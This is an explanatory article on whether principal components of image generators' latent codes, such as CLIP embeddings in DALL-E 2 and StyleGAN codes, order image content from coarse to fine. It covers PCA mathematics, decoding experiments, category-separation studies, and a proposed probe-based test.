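# Do the principal components of image models' latent codes run from coarse to fine?

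## What are the principal components of a latent code, and what would "coarse to fine" mean?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of data points varies most, called principal components, and ranks them by how much of the variation each carries. Researchers often apply it to latent codes, the lists of numbers from which many image generators build their pictures. A common account is that the components run from coarse to fine, with the leading ones determining what kind of thing appears in the picture and the later ones determining details such as its exact shape. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) describe them in roughly those terms in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Whether the account is right depends on which codes one analyses and, to a surprising degree, on what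 one means by "coarse".

### Latent codes and the networks around them

A latent code is a vector, often of several hundred numbers, that represents one image. An encoder is a neural network that reduces an image to a code, and a decoder is one that turns a code into pixels. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together, with a penalty for differences between the original image and its reconstruction. Most current image generators use an autoencoder. *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) describes how engineers first train the autoencoder and freeze it, then train a second model to produce new codes, which the decoder turns into images. The code in these systems is usually a grid of vectors, laid out like a very small picture. Older autoencoders typically compressed the whole image into a single vector.

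A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator, which acts as the decoder, takes a vector of random numbers and outputs an image. The generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. In StyleGAN, a widely studied family of GANs, a small network first converts the random vector z into another vector, w, which controls the layers that generate the image. Both z and w are latent codes, but PCA gives very different results on the two.

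A diffusion model is trained to reverse a process in which added noise gradually destroys an image's structure. *Perspectives on diffusion* (2023) traces this idea to Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. Diffusion models have almost entirely replaced GANs for everyday image generation.

CLIP, also from OpenAI, consists of one network for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and a fitting caption receive vectors that lie close together. These vectors are called CLIP embeddings. CLIP generates nothing by itself, but Ramesh and colleagues trained a diffusion model to decode its embeddings into images. Because the decoder also starts from random noise, one embedding can yield many different images.

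The numbers in a latent code usually come in no meaningful order, so entry 1 need not matter more than entry 400. *PCA-VAE* (2026) notes that the latents of the variational autoencoder, a common type of autoencoder, "lack a canonical ordering". PCA provides an order that the code itself lacks.

### How PCA finds the components

Take n latent codes x₁, …, xₙ, each with p numbers. The first step is to compute their mean μ and subtract it from every code, so that the cloud of codes sits around zero. The next is to form the covariance matrix

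C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

a p × p table with the variance of each entry on its diagonal and the covariances between entries everywhere else. (Some textbooks divide by n − 1, which changes neither the directions nor their order.) For any direction v of length 1, the variance of the codes along v is vᵀCv. PCA looks for the v that makes this as large as possible.

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C only stretches: Cv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) gives a short proof that the variance is largest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The variance along any direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest one, and it equals the largest one when all the weight is on that eigenvector. This eigenvector is the first principal component,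 and its eigenvalue is the variance along it. The second component has the largest variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The first k components explain a share (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₚ) of the variance.

Truncation to k components replaces a code x by the mean plus its first k components:

x̂ = μ + VₖVₖᵀ(x − μ),

where the columns of Vₖ are the first k eigenvectors. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives, no other k-dimensional flat surface lies closer to the codes in total squared distance.

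Suppose an encoder reduces four images to the codes (8, 5), (6, 7), (2, 3) and (4, 1). Their mean is (5, 4), and subtracting it leaves (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). Each entry has variance (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5, and the covariance between them is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. The covariance matrix, with 5s on the diagonal and 3s elsewhere, has the eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 8, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2. So the first component explains 8/(8 + 2) = 80% of the variance.

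To truncate (8, 5) to one component, we take its centred version (3, 1), which has the coordinate 4/√2 along the first direction. That coordinate contributes (2, 2), and adding the mean gives (7, 6). The code (6, 7) also becomes (7, 6), and the other two both become (3, 2). Each code moves a squared distance of 2, which is the eigenvalue of the discarded component. If the decoder draws a husky from (8, 5) and a wolf from (6, 7), the first component does not distinguish them, even though it accounts for 80% of the variance.

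"Rank" and "truncation" can each mean two different things here. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) describes the components as "rank-ordered" by variance, and a "lower-rank" component in this sense is one near the top of the list, with a large variance. In linear algebra, though, the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains. *Mathematics of Data Science* illustrates this meaning with a photograph of a garden, treated as a matrix of pixel values. A rank-10 approximation, which keeps ten terms of the matrix's decomposition, has the main features but lacks many fine details, and a rank-100 approximation closely resembles the original. "Leading" and "later" are less ambiguous words for components. "Truncation" usually means dropping the later components, but in StyleGAN it means pulling a code towards the mean, which shrinks every component by the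 same factor and drops none.

PCA also doesn't determine what a component means. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, apply it to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The first component, with 78.8% of the variance, is overall size, and the second, with 16.7%, is an aspect of shape. People chose those labels by looking at how each component weights the measurements. The sign of a component is arbitrary, and rescaling some of the variables changes the components. When applied to latent codes, PCA uses only the codes and ignores the decoder, so a large eigenvalue guarantees that the codes differ a lot along that direction, but not that the images do.

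### Codes with no preferred direction

PCA finds no preferred directions in some codes. The random vector z that goes into a GAN usually comes from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, where every entry is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The covariance matrix C is then σ² times the identity matrix, so the variance vᵀCv equals σ² for every direction v of length 1. Every direction is therefore an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The distribution looks the same after any rotation, a symmetry that *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) states formally. Jolliffe and Cadima note that the order of the components is unique except where singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues, up to a constant) are equal, and here they are all equal.

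PCA software ranks the components even when their true variances are tied, because the eigenvalues of any finite sample differ by chance. *Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory* gives the size of this effect with a classic result, the Marčenko–Pastur law. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, and the code length p and the sample size n are both large with p no larger than n, the sample eigenvalues spread over the interval from (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))². For codes of 512 numbers and 2,048 samples, that interval runs from 0.25 to 2.25, so the top component appears to carry nine times the variance of the bottom one even though their true variances are equal. A million samples would narrow the interval to about 0.96 to 1.05. Repeating the analysis on a fresh sample is a simple check, because components that exist only by chance will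 point in different directions the second time.

The directions of z may still differ greatly in how they affect the image. One might turn a head while another barely changes the background. PCA on z can't detect these differences because they depend on the generator's weights. In *GANSpace* (2020), the best-known application of PCA to GANs, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues write that the isotropic distribution "does not indicate which directions are useful", so they instead analyse vectors from further inside the network, such as StyleGAN's w. The Gaussian noise from which a diffusion model starts is also isotropic.

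### What "coarse to fine" can mean

"Coarse to fine" can mean at least three things. In category order, broad kinds (food, animal) come first and narrower kinds (tomato, husky) come later. In spatial order, the overall layout of large patches of light and colour comes first, and edges and texture come later. In signal-processing terms, low spatial frequencies come before high ones. The weakest meaning is that each component changes the image less than the one before it, whatever the change is.

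Suppose we keep only five components of the code for a photograph of a tabby cat asleep at the left end of a striped sofa, then add the rest back. With five components, one generator might show a fox on a garden bench, in perfect focus but on the right-hand side. As more are added, the fox becomes a cat and then a tabby, and the bench becomes a sofa. These components run from coarse to fine in category but have no spatial order, since the fur was sharp from the start and the layout was wrong.

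Another generator might start with a blur that has a dark patch on the left above a pale horizontal band. The layout is already correct, but nobody could tell whether the patch is an animal or a cushion. Outlines come next, then stripes and whiskers, and a viewer can recognize the subject as an animal, as a cat and as a tabby at about the same moment. The image goes from coarse to fine in spatial detail, but hardly at all in category.

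The leading component might instead change the sofa's stripes, which fill most of the frame, while a very late one replaces the cat with a small dog that covers a twentieth of it. The changes get steadily smaller when measured in pixels, but fine texture comes before the kind of animal, which is nearly the opposite of what most people would expect from "coarse to fine".

Real cases are less clear-cut. Ramesh and colleagues contrast the types of objects in a scene with their shapes and exact form, so their description starts with a category and ends with something closer to geometry. *“Principal Components” Enable A New Language of Images* (2025) uses the term "semantic-spectrum coupling" for the mixing of semantic content with spatial frequency. Its illustration includes a PCA of one image autoencoder's codes and a plot of what the components contribute to the generated image's frequency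 spectrum.

Even "how much the image changes" depends on how the change is measured. *Generative modelling in latent space* points out that people barely notice if every blade of grass in a field differs between two pictures, but a difference of similar size in a dog's eyes is obvious. Ranking components by a pixel count could therefore give a different order from ranking them by what people notice.

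### Three ways of looking at a component

Since the components are directions in a space of numbers, researchers have to decode them into pictures to see what they do. The most direct way is to truncate codes to k components, decode them, and raise k step by step, as in the DALL-E 2 experiment. This shows which features of an image a given decoder can recover from the leading components alone, but the decoder may also add details of its own, because it has learned to produce complete, plausible images. If the truncated code holds only enough to suggest a container, for example, the decoder may still draw a bottle. Decoding the same truncated code from several random starting points helps identify these added details, because they tend to vary between the resulting images.

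A truncated code is also an unusual input. It lies closer to the mean than the original, and at k = 0 all images share one code. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a related problem in small language models trained to match brackets. When they reduced some of a model's internal vectors to four dimensions, its predictions stayed nearly the same as the original model's on familiar bracket patterns but differed considerably on unfamiliar ones. Their experiments didn't involve images, but components computed from one collection of images may also leave out what matters for another.

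A traversal moves a code along one component, leaves the others fixed, and decodes a row of images along the way. It shows how a direction changes a particular picture, and it exposes entangled directions, such as one that turns a head and changes apparent gender at the same time. The size of the effect depends partly on the step size. Härkönen and colleagues display their components from −2 to +2 standard deviations. On that scale, the two components in the example above would move the code by up to 5.7 and 2.8 units, so a weaker effect from the later one could simply reflect a shorter step. Using equal distances removes that bias but may push the code to places where real codes never occur. That risk depends on the direction. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) tests straight-line moves in StyleGAN2's w space along a ranked set of directions computed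 around a given code, which are not the same as principal components. At every step size tested, moves along the first directions stay inside the region the model has learned, while moves along directions past a certain rank tend to leave it. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* that viewing dimensions one at a time makes it harder to understand how they interact.

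The remaining test deals with interactions better, because it varies many components at once. Researchers fix some of a code's components, draw the others at random, decode a batch of images, and look for what the images share. Then they swap the two groups. Härkönen and colleagues did this with a StyleGAN2 model of cats, fixing the first 8 of 512 components and randomising the other 504, and then the reverse. This can show that leading and later components control different aspects of the image, but not what each of the eight does.

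They also repeated the procedure with eight random directions as a control. Fixing those left almost everything free to change, and randomising them changed almost nothing. The comparison is useful, but some of the contrast must come from how far the codes moved, because eight random directions out of 512 hold on average about 1.6% of the variance, while the eight leading components hold the most that any eight perpendicular directions can. A stricter control would compare the leading components with other groups of directions that have the same total variance, to see whether the kind of change still differs.

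## What did the DALL-E 2 experiment on CLIP embeddings show?

The usual coarse-to-fine account comes from one figure and a short passage in the DALL-E 2 paper. Ramesh and colleagues applied PCA to CLIP embeddings to make them shorter, then decoded some truncated embeddings to see what the components contained. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, is now a historical system. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) analyses AI-made paintings that come partly from much newer generators, such as Midjourney 7, Flux.2 and OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5.

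### A generator in two stages

DALL-E 2 makes a picture from a caption in two steps. A network called the prior produces a CLIP image embedding that would suit the caption, and a diffusion model, the decoder, produces an image from that embedding. With y for the caption, z for the image embedding and x for the image,

P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) P(z | y).

The last factor is the prior, and the one before it is the decoder, which can also take the caption as input. The equation holds because CLIP assigns exactly one embedding to each image. Ramesh and colleagues call the design unCLIP, since the decoder inverts CLIP's image encoder.

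The prior is useful even though CLIP also embeds captions, because a caption fits many different images and its embedding doesn't coincide with theirs. The researchers tested this on small models using Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The full system reached an FID of 7.99, compared with 16.55 when they skipped the prior and fed caption embeddings straight to the decoder.

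### Why one prior used ordered components

The team built two versions of the prior. One was a diffusion model that produced all 1,024 numbers of the embedding together. The other was autoregressive: it predicted the embedding one piece at a time from the caption and the earlier pieces, much as a language model predicts words. For this version, the researchers applied PCA to the embeddings and kept 319 components. They sorted these by eigenvalue, largest first, rounded each coordinate to one of 1,024 levels, and trained the network to predict them in that order. This cut the sequence to less than a third of its original length and made training more stable.

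The embeddings lost little in the process. Ramesh and colleagues report an average mean squared error of less than 1% for the reconstructed embeddings, but they don't specify what it is a percentage of. If they mean the total variance, the 319 components explain more than 99% of it. If they mean the embeddings' average squared length, the result is somewhat weaker, because part of that length comes from the mean, which truncation always keeps. For example, if the mean accounted for half of the squared length, an error of 1% of the squared length would be 2% of the variance. On either reading, the embeddings vary mainly in far fewer directions than they have dimensions.

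The embeddings have a low rank partly because OpenAI trained this particular CLIP model with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM computes each update at nearby weights where the loss is higher, instead of at the current weights, which favours solutions that still work when the weights change a little. According to Ramesh and colleagues, it drastically reduced the rank of CLIP's embeddings and slightly improved the model's scores.

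Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, studied the effect more systematically by counting how many principal components it takes to explain 99% of the variance. In the last block of one image classifier, SAM lowered the count from 680 to 617. In a model trained on matching photographs and captions, much like CLIP, the count fell for both the image and the text network. They also forced a low rank directly by inserting a narrow layer. This barely changed how well the model matched images with captions, whereas SAM clearly improved it, so they consider the low rank a useful side effect. Because SAM lowers the count, the first 20 components would probably hold a smaller share of the variance in a model trained without it, which makes a number like "20 components" hard to apply to other versions of CLIP.

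DALL-E 2's success is weak evidence about whether the order of the components is meaningful. An autoregressive model can predict numbers in any order, and Ramesh and colleagues report no comparison with a shuffled order. The diffusion prior, which doesn't use the order, gave better results with less computation. Its FID on a standard set of captioned photographs was 10.39, against 10.63 for the autoregressive prior (lower is better).

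### From 20 components to 320

For the figure, the researchers truncated the CLIP embeddings of a handful of images to 20, 30, 40, 80, 120, 160, 200 and 320 principal components. They decoded every truncated embedding with the same random seed, so differences between the reconstructions of one image come from the embedding and not from the starting noise. Each row of the figure shows the eight reconstructions of one image, followed by the original.

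From these images, Ramesh and colleagues concluded that the early components preserve the types of objects and the later ones preserve their shapes and exact form. In the one scene they discuss specifically, the early components "seem to encode that there is food and perhaps a container present", and the later ones encode tomatoes and a bottle.

The example fits an order from broad to narrow categories, since tomatoes are a kind of food and a bottle is a kind of container. In both the example and the general description, the researchers don't mention what the objects are made of or where they are in the frame. They did not claim that the leading components fix the composition or that the later ones add materials.

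The full embedding does seem to hold some information about composition. Zbinden (2022), in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, built a smaller, open system based on DALL-E 2 and used it to reconstruct photographs from their CLIP embeddings. Objects often appeared in the same positions as in the originals. Zbinden used complete embeddings, though, so we can't tell from this result whether the positions depend on leading or later components.

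### How much follows from the pictures

The series starts at 20 components, so it provides no evidence about the first or second component alone, or about any order among the first 20. Twenty numbers can hold a lot of information, since even if each could only be high or low, they would distinguish more than a million combinations.

Asperti's results show that a leading component can be very different from a broad category. In a mixed collection of paintings by humans and by AI, the first two components of the CLIP embeddings largely separate the two groups, although nobody trained CLIP to do this. Asperti then altered individual AI-made images to move them along the first component. One image moved from 0.03 to 0.43 with almost invisible changes, since no pixel value changed by more than 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asperti stresses that these components are specific to this collection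 of paintings and don't describe CLIP in general. The same caution applies to DALL-E 2, whose components presumably reflect the roughly 250 million images used to train the prior.

Logic also explains some of the order in the tomato example. A picture of tomatoes is a picture of food, so a series of reconstructions that ends with tomatoes can't show food later than it shows tomatoes, whichever directions are added first. Both could appear at once, so the delay between them is still informative. A more informative test would remove the leading components and keep the rest, but Ramesh and colleagues don't show images from such a test. If the later components carry shape and exact form, the mean plus components 21 to 320 might decode to the wrong kind of object with the right outline.

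Alternatively, the images may look generic because truncation moves the codes closer to the mean. If the first 20 components accounted for 36% of a code's squared distance from the mean, multiplying all the components by 0.6 would bring the code as close to the mean as keeping only those 20 (0.6² = 0.36), without removing any. If this shrunken code also decoded to some unspecific food, we could learn little about the later components in particular from the missing tomatoes.

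The figure comes without a score, a larger sample or a comparison with random directions. A score would not be hard to produce. *“Principal Components” Enable A New Language of Images* reports how often CLIP recognizes the right category in images reconstructed from shortened codes, though its codes are a different kind, trained to be ordered. Other researchers have measured components of CLIP embeddings without decoding them. In *LiteEmbed* (2026), for example, the first component of CLIP's text embeddings mainly separates broad categories, and the fourth separates breeds.

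### Detail that the code doesn't contain

The decoder fills in details that a truncated code doesn't specify, so a viewer can't tell which details in one of these images came from the code. Using the same seed throughout doesn't solve this problem and may even hide it, because a detail the decoder added can persist from one reconstruction to the next when the starting noise is the same.

DALL-E 2's main decoder produces an image of only 64 × 64 pixels. Two other networks then enlarge it, first to 256 × 256 and then to 1,024 × 1,024, and add the finest detail. These networks work from the smaller image and don't receive the embedding, so crisp fur or sharp leaves in a picture made from 20 components wouldn't show that those components encode texture.

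Ramesh and colleagues also decoded the same full embedding several times, with some randomness in the process, and looked at what stayed the same. In variations of a surrealist painting, a clock and the style reappeared while other aspects of the image changed. They list shape and orientation among the aspects that vary. So even the full embedding doesn't completely determine an object's shape, and the later components can only partly encode its "exact form".

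With truncated embeddings, even this procedure could leave some doubt. If ten decodings of a 20-component code all showed a bottle, the code might specify a bottle, or the decoder might add one by default because bottles appeared so often next to food in its training images.

Decoding can still reveal information that simpler tests miss. Ramesh and colleagues took a photograph of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod", which CLIP classified as an iPod with a probability of 99.98%. The classification alone would have suggested that the embedding had lost the apple, but the decoder produced apples from it most of the time and never an iPod. In some scenes, though, the decoder mixed up the colours of objects even with the full embedding. The researchers suspect that CLIP embeddings don't explicitly record which attribute belongs to which object.

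*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) describes a way to get an image from a CLIP embedding without a trained decoder, by optimizing the image until its embedding matches the given one. The embeddings had 512 numbers, and the images had 150,528 values. Two reconstructions of each image agreed on the main objects, colours and overall layout but differed in fine details. These reconstructions used complete embeddings. It would be useful to try truncated ones too, because a detail that appeared with both a trained decoder and optimization would be less likely to be an artifact of the decoder.

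### Later decodings of CLIP embeddings

The closest follow-up to the original figure is an informal project by Smith, who applied PCA to CLIP embeddings and decoded the results with openly available unCLIP models. Smith got the idea from the DALL-E 2 images made from 20 components, which Smith thought still captured "the general concept". Smith wanted to get an intuitive feel for the directions, not to test their order, and calls the value of this kind of interpretation "a bit subjective".

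Zbinden's open system decoded the average of two embeddings, one of a mountain and one of a beach, into a plausible scene with both. Subtracting one embedding from another, which should have left only a palm tree, gave a strange image, probably because the resulting code was unlike any the decoder was trained on. Truncation is closer to averaging than to subtraction, since it sets every later component to its average value. This gives a slight reason to trust the DALL-E 2 figure, although Zbinden didn't decode any truncated codes.

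*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* simplified CLIP embeddings with a sparse autoencoder instead of PCA. The autoencoder rebuilds each embedding from a small number of learned features, and the rebuilt embeddings explained 88% of the variance. When the researchers decoded them with Kandinsky 2.2, an open diffusion model, the images had often lost some of their aesthetic quality, so the researchers had to add the missing part of each embedding back in. That part isn't the same as the later principal components, but it held only 12% of the variance and still made a visible difference, affecting the look of the whole picture more than the kind or shape of any object.

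Researchers also use unCLIP decoders to improve CLIP itself. *un²CLIP* (2025) keeps such a decoder fixed and retrains CLIP's image encoder so that its embeddings capture more visual detail. Comparing images decoded from the old and new encoders' embeddings shows what has changed.

Herzog and Wang (2026) report a result that complicates the idea that the largest differences between CLIP embeddings are differences in the kind of object. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, they searched a simple collection of cat and dog photographs. Searching with a text embedding gave a retrieval score of 99.3, but searching with the embedding of another photograph gave only 87.1. They attribute the gap to everything else two photographs can have in common, which can make a photograph of a cat more similar to one of a dog than to one of another cat. To compare images by category,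 they project the images onto components computed from short captions containing class names, rather than onto the principal components of the image embeddings.

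## Do the components match categories when this is measured?

Another way to test for category order is to take codes for labelled images or words and calculate which components separate the labels. This avoids judging decoded pictures by eye, which the DALL-E 2 figure requires. However, most such studies analyse encoders' embeddings, which are not always generators' codes. CLIP's image embeddings are both, because DALL-E 2 decodes them. Many other encoders only classify or compare images, and no decoder turns their embeddings into pictures.

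An encoder's training affects how it arranges categories. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) trained one encoder design in two ways on small images of digits, clothes, and animals and vehicles. When the encoder was trained to classify, images of the same class moved close together, and the animals and vehicles formed two larger groups, although neither group was a label. When it was trained to reconstruct the images as part of an autoencoder, these clusters were weak or missing. The plots show which codes are neighbours, not which directions have the most variance, so they don't test the order of the components. But most current generators take their latent codes from autoencoders, so an order found in a classifier's embeddings may not hold for those codes.

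### Broad categories along the first component

The clearest numbers come from text embeddings of class names. *LiteEmbed*, which presents a method for teaching CLIP rare classes from a few pictures, applied PCA to the text embeddings of 75 classes from five categories (dogs, cats, vehicles, food and buildings). For each component, it divided the average distance between classes from different categories by the average distance between classes from the same category. The ratio was 5.02 on the first component and averaged 1.62 on components 2 to 5.

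So the first component mostly separates broad categories. The next four also favour broad distinctions over fine ones, but much less strongly. Their ratio of 1.62 means that two classes from different categories lie 62% farther apart than two from the same category. That ratio is an average, so it could hide large differences between the second component and the fifth.

The main illustration in *LiteEmbed* shows only components 1 and 4. On the first, a British Shorthair cat and an SUV are much farther apart than two cat breeds, the Maine Coon and the Bengal. On the fourth, the distances between categories shrink and differences between breeds dominate. The contrast is real, but two components can't establish a trend when 75 embeddings can have up to 74 with some variance. The fourth might be unusually good at separating breeds, or the tenth might separate food from buildings.

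The researchers also picked the ten pairs of classes that the first component separates most. Each pair joined classes from different categories, and their separation fell by 76% on components 2 to 5. Some drop was expected, since pairs chosen for being far apart in one direction will usually be closer in others, and the later components have less variance. The reverse test is more convincing. Pairs from the same category that were far apart on the second component were only 22% as far apart on the first, even though the first has more variance.

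*LiteEmbed* uses the supposed coarse-to-fine order to add new classes. It runs a small PCA on related broad terms and easily confused classes, then keeps the new embedding close to the broad terms along the leading components and pushes it away from the confusable classes along the later ones. On 80 Indian dishes, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.6% when the embedding was only kept close to the broad terms, and to 69.1% when it was also pushed away from the confusable classes. The comparison doesn't include a version that pushes along random directions, so it doesn't show that the gain depends on the later components.

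The first principal component of CLIP's image embeddings also seems to capture a broad distinction. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) applied PCA to embeddings of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and showed the five images at each end of the leading components. CLIP's first component runs from natural objects to manufactured ones. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the first runs from colourful natural scenes to manufactured objects with little colour, so a difference in category coincides with one in colour.

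Even some networks trained on categories lack a broad first component. Mehta and Bonner plotted 1,854 kinds of object on the first two components of a network that had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Animals, food and vehicles didn't form the distinct groups seen in a plot based on human similarity judgments, but they did in a network trained on only eight broad classes.

### Later components and the category tree

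Those eight classes themselves came from principal components. Mehta and Bonner wanted to know how finely a network has to distinguish images before its internal representation resembles human vision. To make coarse labels, they split the images at the median of each of the first six components. The first component gives two classes, the first two give four, and all six give 64. The first three give the eight classes, labeled 000 to 111. An image above the median on the first and third components and below it on the second belongs to class 101.

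Each additional component divides the existing classes, so the labels are nested like the levels of a category tree. But in a tree of named categories, each branch divides in its own way, such as animals into mammals and birds, and vehicles into cars and boats. The median cuts divide every branch along the same direction. CLIP's second component has large cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other, so cutting it at the median also sorts trucks and teapots by whether their embeddings lie slightly closer to the cat end or the fruit end.

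This could make the component look less like part of a tree than it is. If manufactured objects all lie near the middle, the component mainly distinguishes kinds of natural things, as a branch of a tree would, and the median cut through the trucks is arbitrary. The five images at each end can't settle this, because none of them come from the middle.

With CLIP's components, the 64 classes range in size from 2,040 to 64,403 images. Each would hold about 19,700 if the side an image fell on for one component gave no information about its side for the others. PCA removes only linear relationships between components, so other kinds of dependence can remain. Some combinations of features are evidently much more common than others, as we would expect if the images formed clusters, but the sizes don't show whether any such clusters are named categories.

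Mehta and Bonner trained networks from scratch on the coarse labels and compared them with networks trained on the original 1,000 classes. They measured how differently each network represented every pair of images, then correlated these differences with differences in brain responses or in human similarity judgments. Networks trained on as few as eight classes had correlations with brain responses as strong as the 1,000-class network's or stronger, in both people and macaques, and clearly stronger correlations with the similarity judgments.

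For comparison, the researchers also trained networks on labels from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. These networks did better than the 1,000-class network on the similarity judgments when they had 10 or more classes, but they did better on responses in the human visual cortex only when they had 57. Splitting along components therefore needed fewer classes than WordNet to reach a similar result. The comparison isn't entirely even, because each median cut produces two equal halves, while WordNet's groups can differ greatly in size. The researchers also trained only one network for each WordNet level, compared with three for each set of component labels.

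They made another eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class network on the human brain responses and beat it on similarity judgments, though it fell slightly short of the one trained on CLIP's components. Only the natural-or-artificial distinction resembles a description of either of CLIP's first two components. Very different labels can evidently produce networks with similar scores, so such scores don't show that the component splits match named categories.

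A simple, direct measure would be to count how often images of the same ImageNet class or WordNet group fall on the same side of a split, but Mehta and Bonner don't report this. They also don't make labels from later components, so we can't tell whether the leading ones work better than, say, components 101 to 106. They say they don't consider the leading components the only coarse dimensions that work, or the best.

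A further reason for caution is that keeping the leading components of a detailed representation is not equivalent to learning broad categories. Mehta and Bonner kept only the first k components of the 1,000-class network's representation, for values of k from 1 to 50, and did the same with a network trained on coarse labels. The coarsely trained network scored higher from k = 3 onwards. The two should have scored about the same at small k if the first network's leading components amounted to a coarse classification.

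### Different collections, different components

The leading components depend on the collection of images, as the split between human and AI-made paintings in Asperti's data showed. The AI-made paintings came from 19 generators prompted to imitate Western styles from the Renaissance onwards, and many of the human paintings came from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. This distinction is broad, but it doesn't belong in a tree of depicted things, which one would expect to branch into portraits, landscapes and still lifes.

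It doesn't fit neatly into a spatial order either. Converting the paintings to greyscale left most of the separation intact, as did shrinking them to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarging them again. At 24 × 24 pixels, the two groups largely overlapped, although a picture that small still has its main areas of light and dark. The finest details seem to matter little, but the overall layout isn't enough to separate the groups.

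Asperti also predicted each painting's position on the components from scattering coefficients, which measure the strength of edges and textures at several scales and how they combine. The coefficients accounted for about 60% of the variation along each of the first two components. Asperti concludes that much of the relevant structure is intermediate in size. In this collection, the leading components of CLIP's embeddings reflect something between texture and layout. A collection of only human paintings would have no difference between human and AI paintings for the components to capture.

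Changing the encoder also changes the components. Pandolfo and colleagues compared the first 20 components of several pairs of vision models on the same small photographs. The components matched worst when the models had different architectures, and better when the models differed only in a detail such as how the images were padded. So component 4 in one model may not correspond to component 4 in another.

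The share of variance in the leading components also varies between models. Pandolfo and colleagues studied embeddings from roughly 1,700 models and found that those trained on a larger version of ImageNet spread their variance over more directions, so their top components explained less of it. Larger models within a family also used more directions, but their variance was less evenly distributed. The first 20 components can therefore hold a different share of the information in each model.

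One of their plots labels its axes PC 1 to PC 6, but the axes come from UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together and doesn't rank its axes by variance. Cats separate from dogs and bears on axis 5, and dogs separate from bears on axis 4. The plot does show categories within categories, but the finer distinction's lower axis number neither supports nor contradicts an order among principal components.

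### Sex and identity in pictures of faces

Older research on face recognition tested both ends of the list. In *Classifying Faces by Race and Sex Using an Autoassociative Memory* (1991), O'Toole, Abdi and Deffenbacher trained an autoassociative memory, a simple network that learns to reproduce its inputs, to recognise faces. Researchers can break down what such a network has learned into eigenvectors, much as in PCA. Further work in 1993 found that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues were best for identifying a face's sex, while those with smaller eigenvalues were better for telling known faces from unknown ones.

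This is close to what category order would predict, since sex, which each face shares with about half of the others, comes early and the features of individuals come later. It also shows that the components that best reconstruct the data needn't be the best for recognition. But the inputs were pixel values, not latent codes from a modern network. The leading eigenvectors also contained mostly low spatial frequencies and the later ones mostly high, so sex might come first because it affects large areas of the picture. The category order would then be a by-product of a spatial one.

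The later eigenvectors also change considerably from one sample of faces to another, whereas the first few remain stable. The later ones may therefore work better for recognising known faces partly because they describe peculiarities of the faces in the sample. A test on new photographs of the same people would help separate this effect from a general ability to represent identity.

Broad categories seem to be much easier to find in the leading principal components of pixels when every picture shows a face than when the pictures are more varied, as in ImageNet. When Mehta and Bonner made their coarse labels from the principal components of ImageNet's pixels, the resulting networks matched brain responses in the higher visual areas less well than an untrained network did.

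### What a decisive test would measure

None of these studies measures how well broad and narrow categories can be predicted from the components as their number grows. That test needs images labelled at several levels. CIFAR-100, for instance, has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, and *SEMASIA* includes both sets of labels alongside its embeddings, so testing encoders would require no new embeddings. For a generator, one would first need the codes of a labelled set of images.

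After finding the components on one part of the data, researchers would keep the first k and train two kinds of linear probe, a simple classifier that tests what a code contains. One would predict an image's group, and the other would choose among the five classes within the correct group. Predicting all 100 classes at once would be less informative, because a class implies its group, as tomatoes imply food. Accuracy on new images then has to be put on a common scale:

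s(k) = (a(k) − c) / (a(p) − c),

where a(k) is the accuracy with k components, a(p) is the accuracy with the full code, and c is the accuracy of guessing. For equally common classes, c is 5% for the 20 groups and 20% for the five classes within a group.

Suppose the full code gives 85% accuracy on groups and 80% on classes within them, while ten components give 65% and 44%. If chance accuracy is 5% for groups and 20% for classes, the scores are (65 − 5)/(85 − 5) = 0.75 for groups and (44 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.40 for classes. The ten components recover much more of the information about groups than about classes, but any ten directions might do the same, because broad groups are often easier to tell apart.

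To measure how much of the difference this explains, researchers would rotate the codes at random, keep ten of the new coordinates, and repeat the test many times. If the average scores were 0.40 for groups and 0.30 for classes, the gap would be 0.10, compared with 0.35 for the principal components. The additional 0.25 would be evidence of category order. If the random gap were also 0.35, the leading components would be no more biased toward broad categories than random coordinates are. For an isotropic code, such as a GAN's random input, the gap should not differ consistently between principal components and random coordinates.

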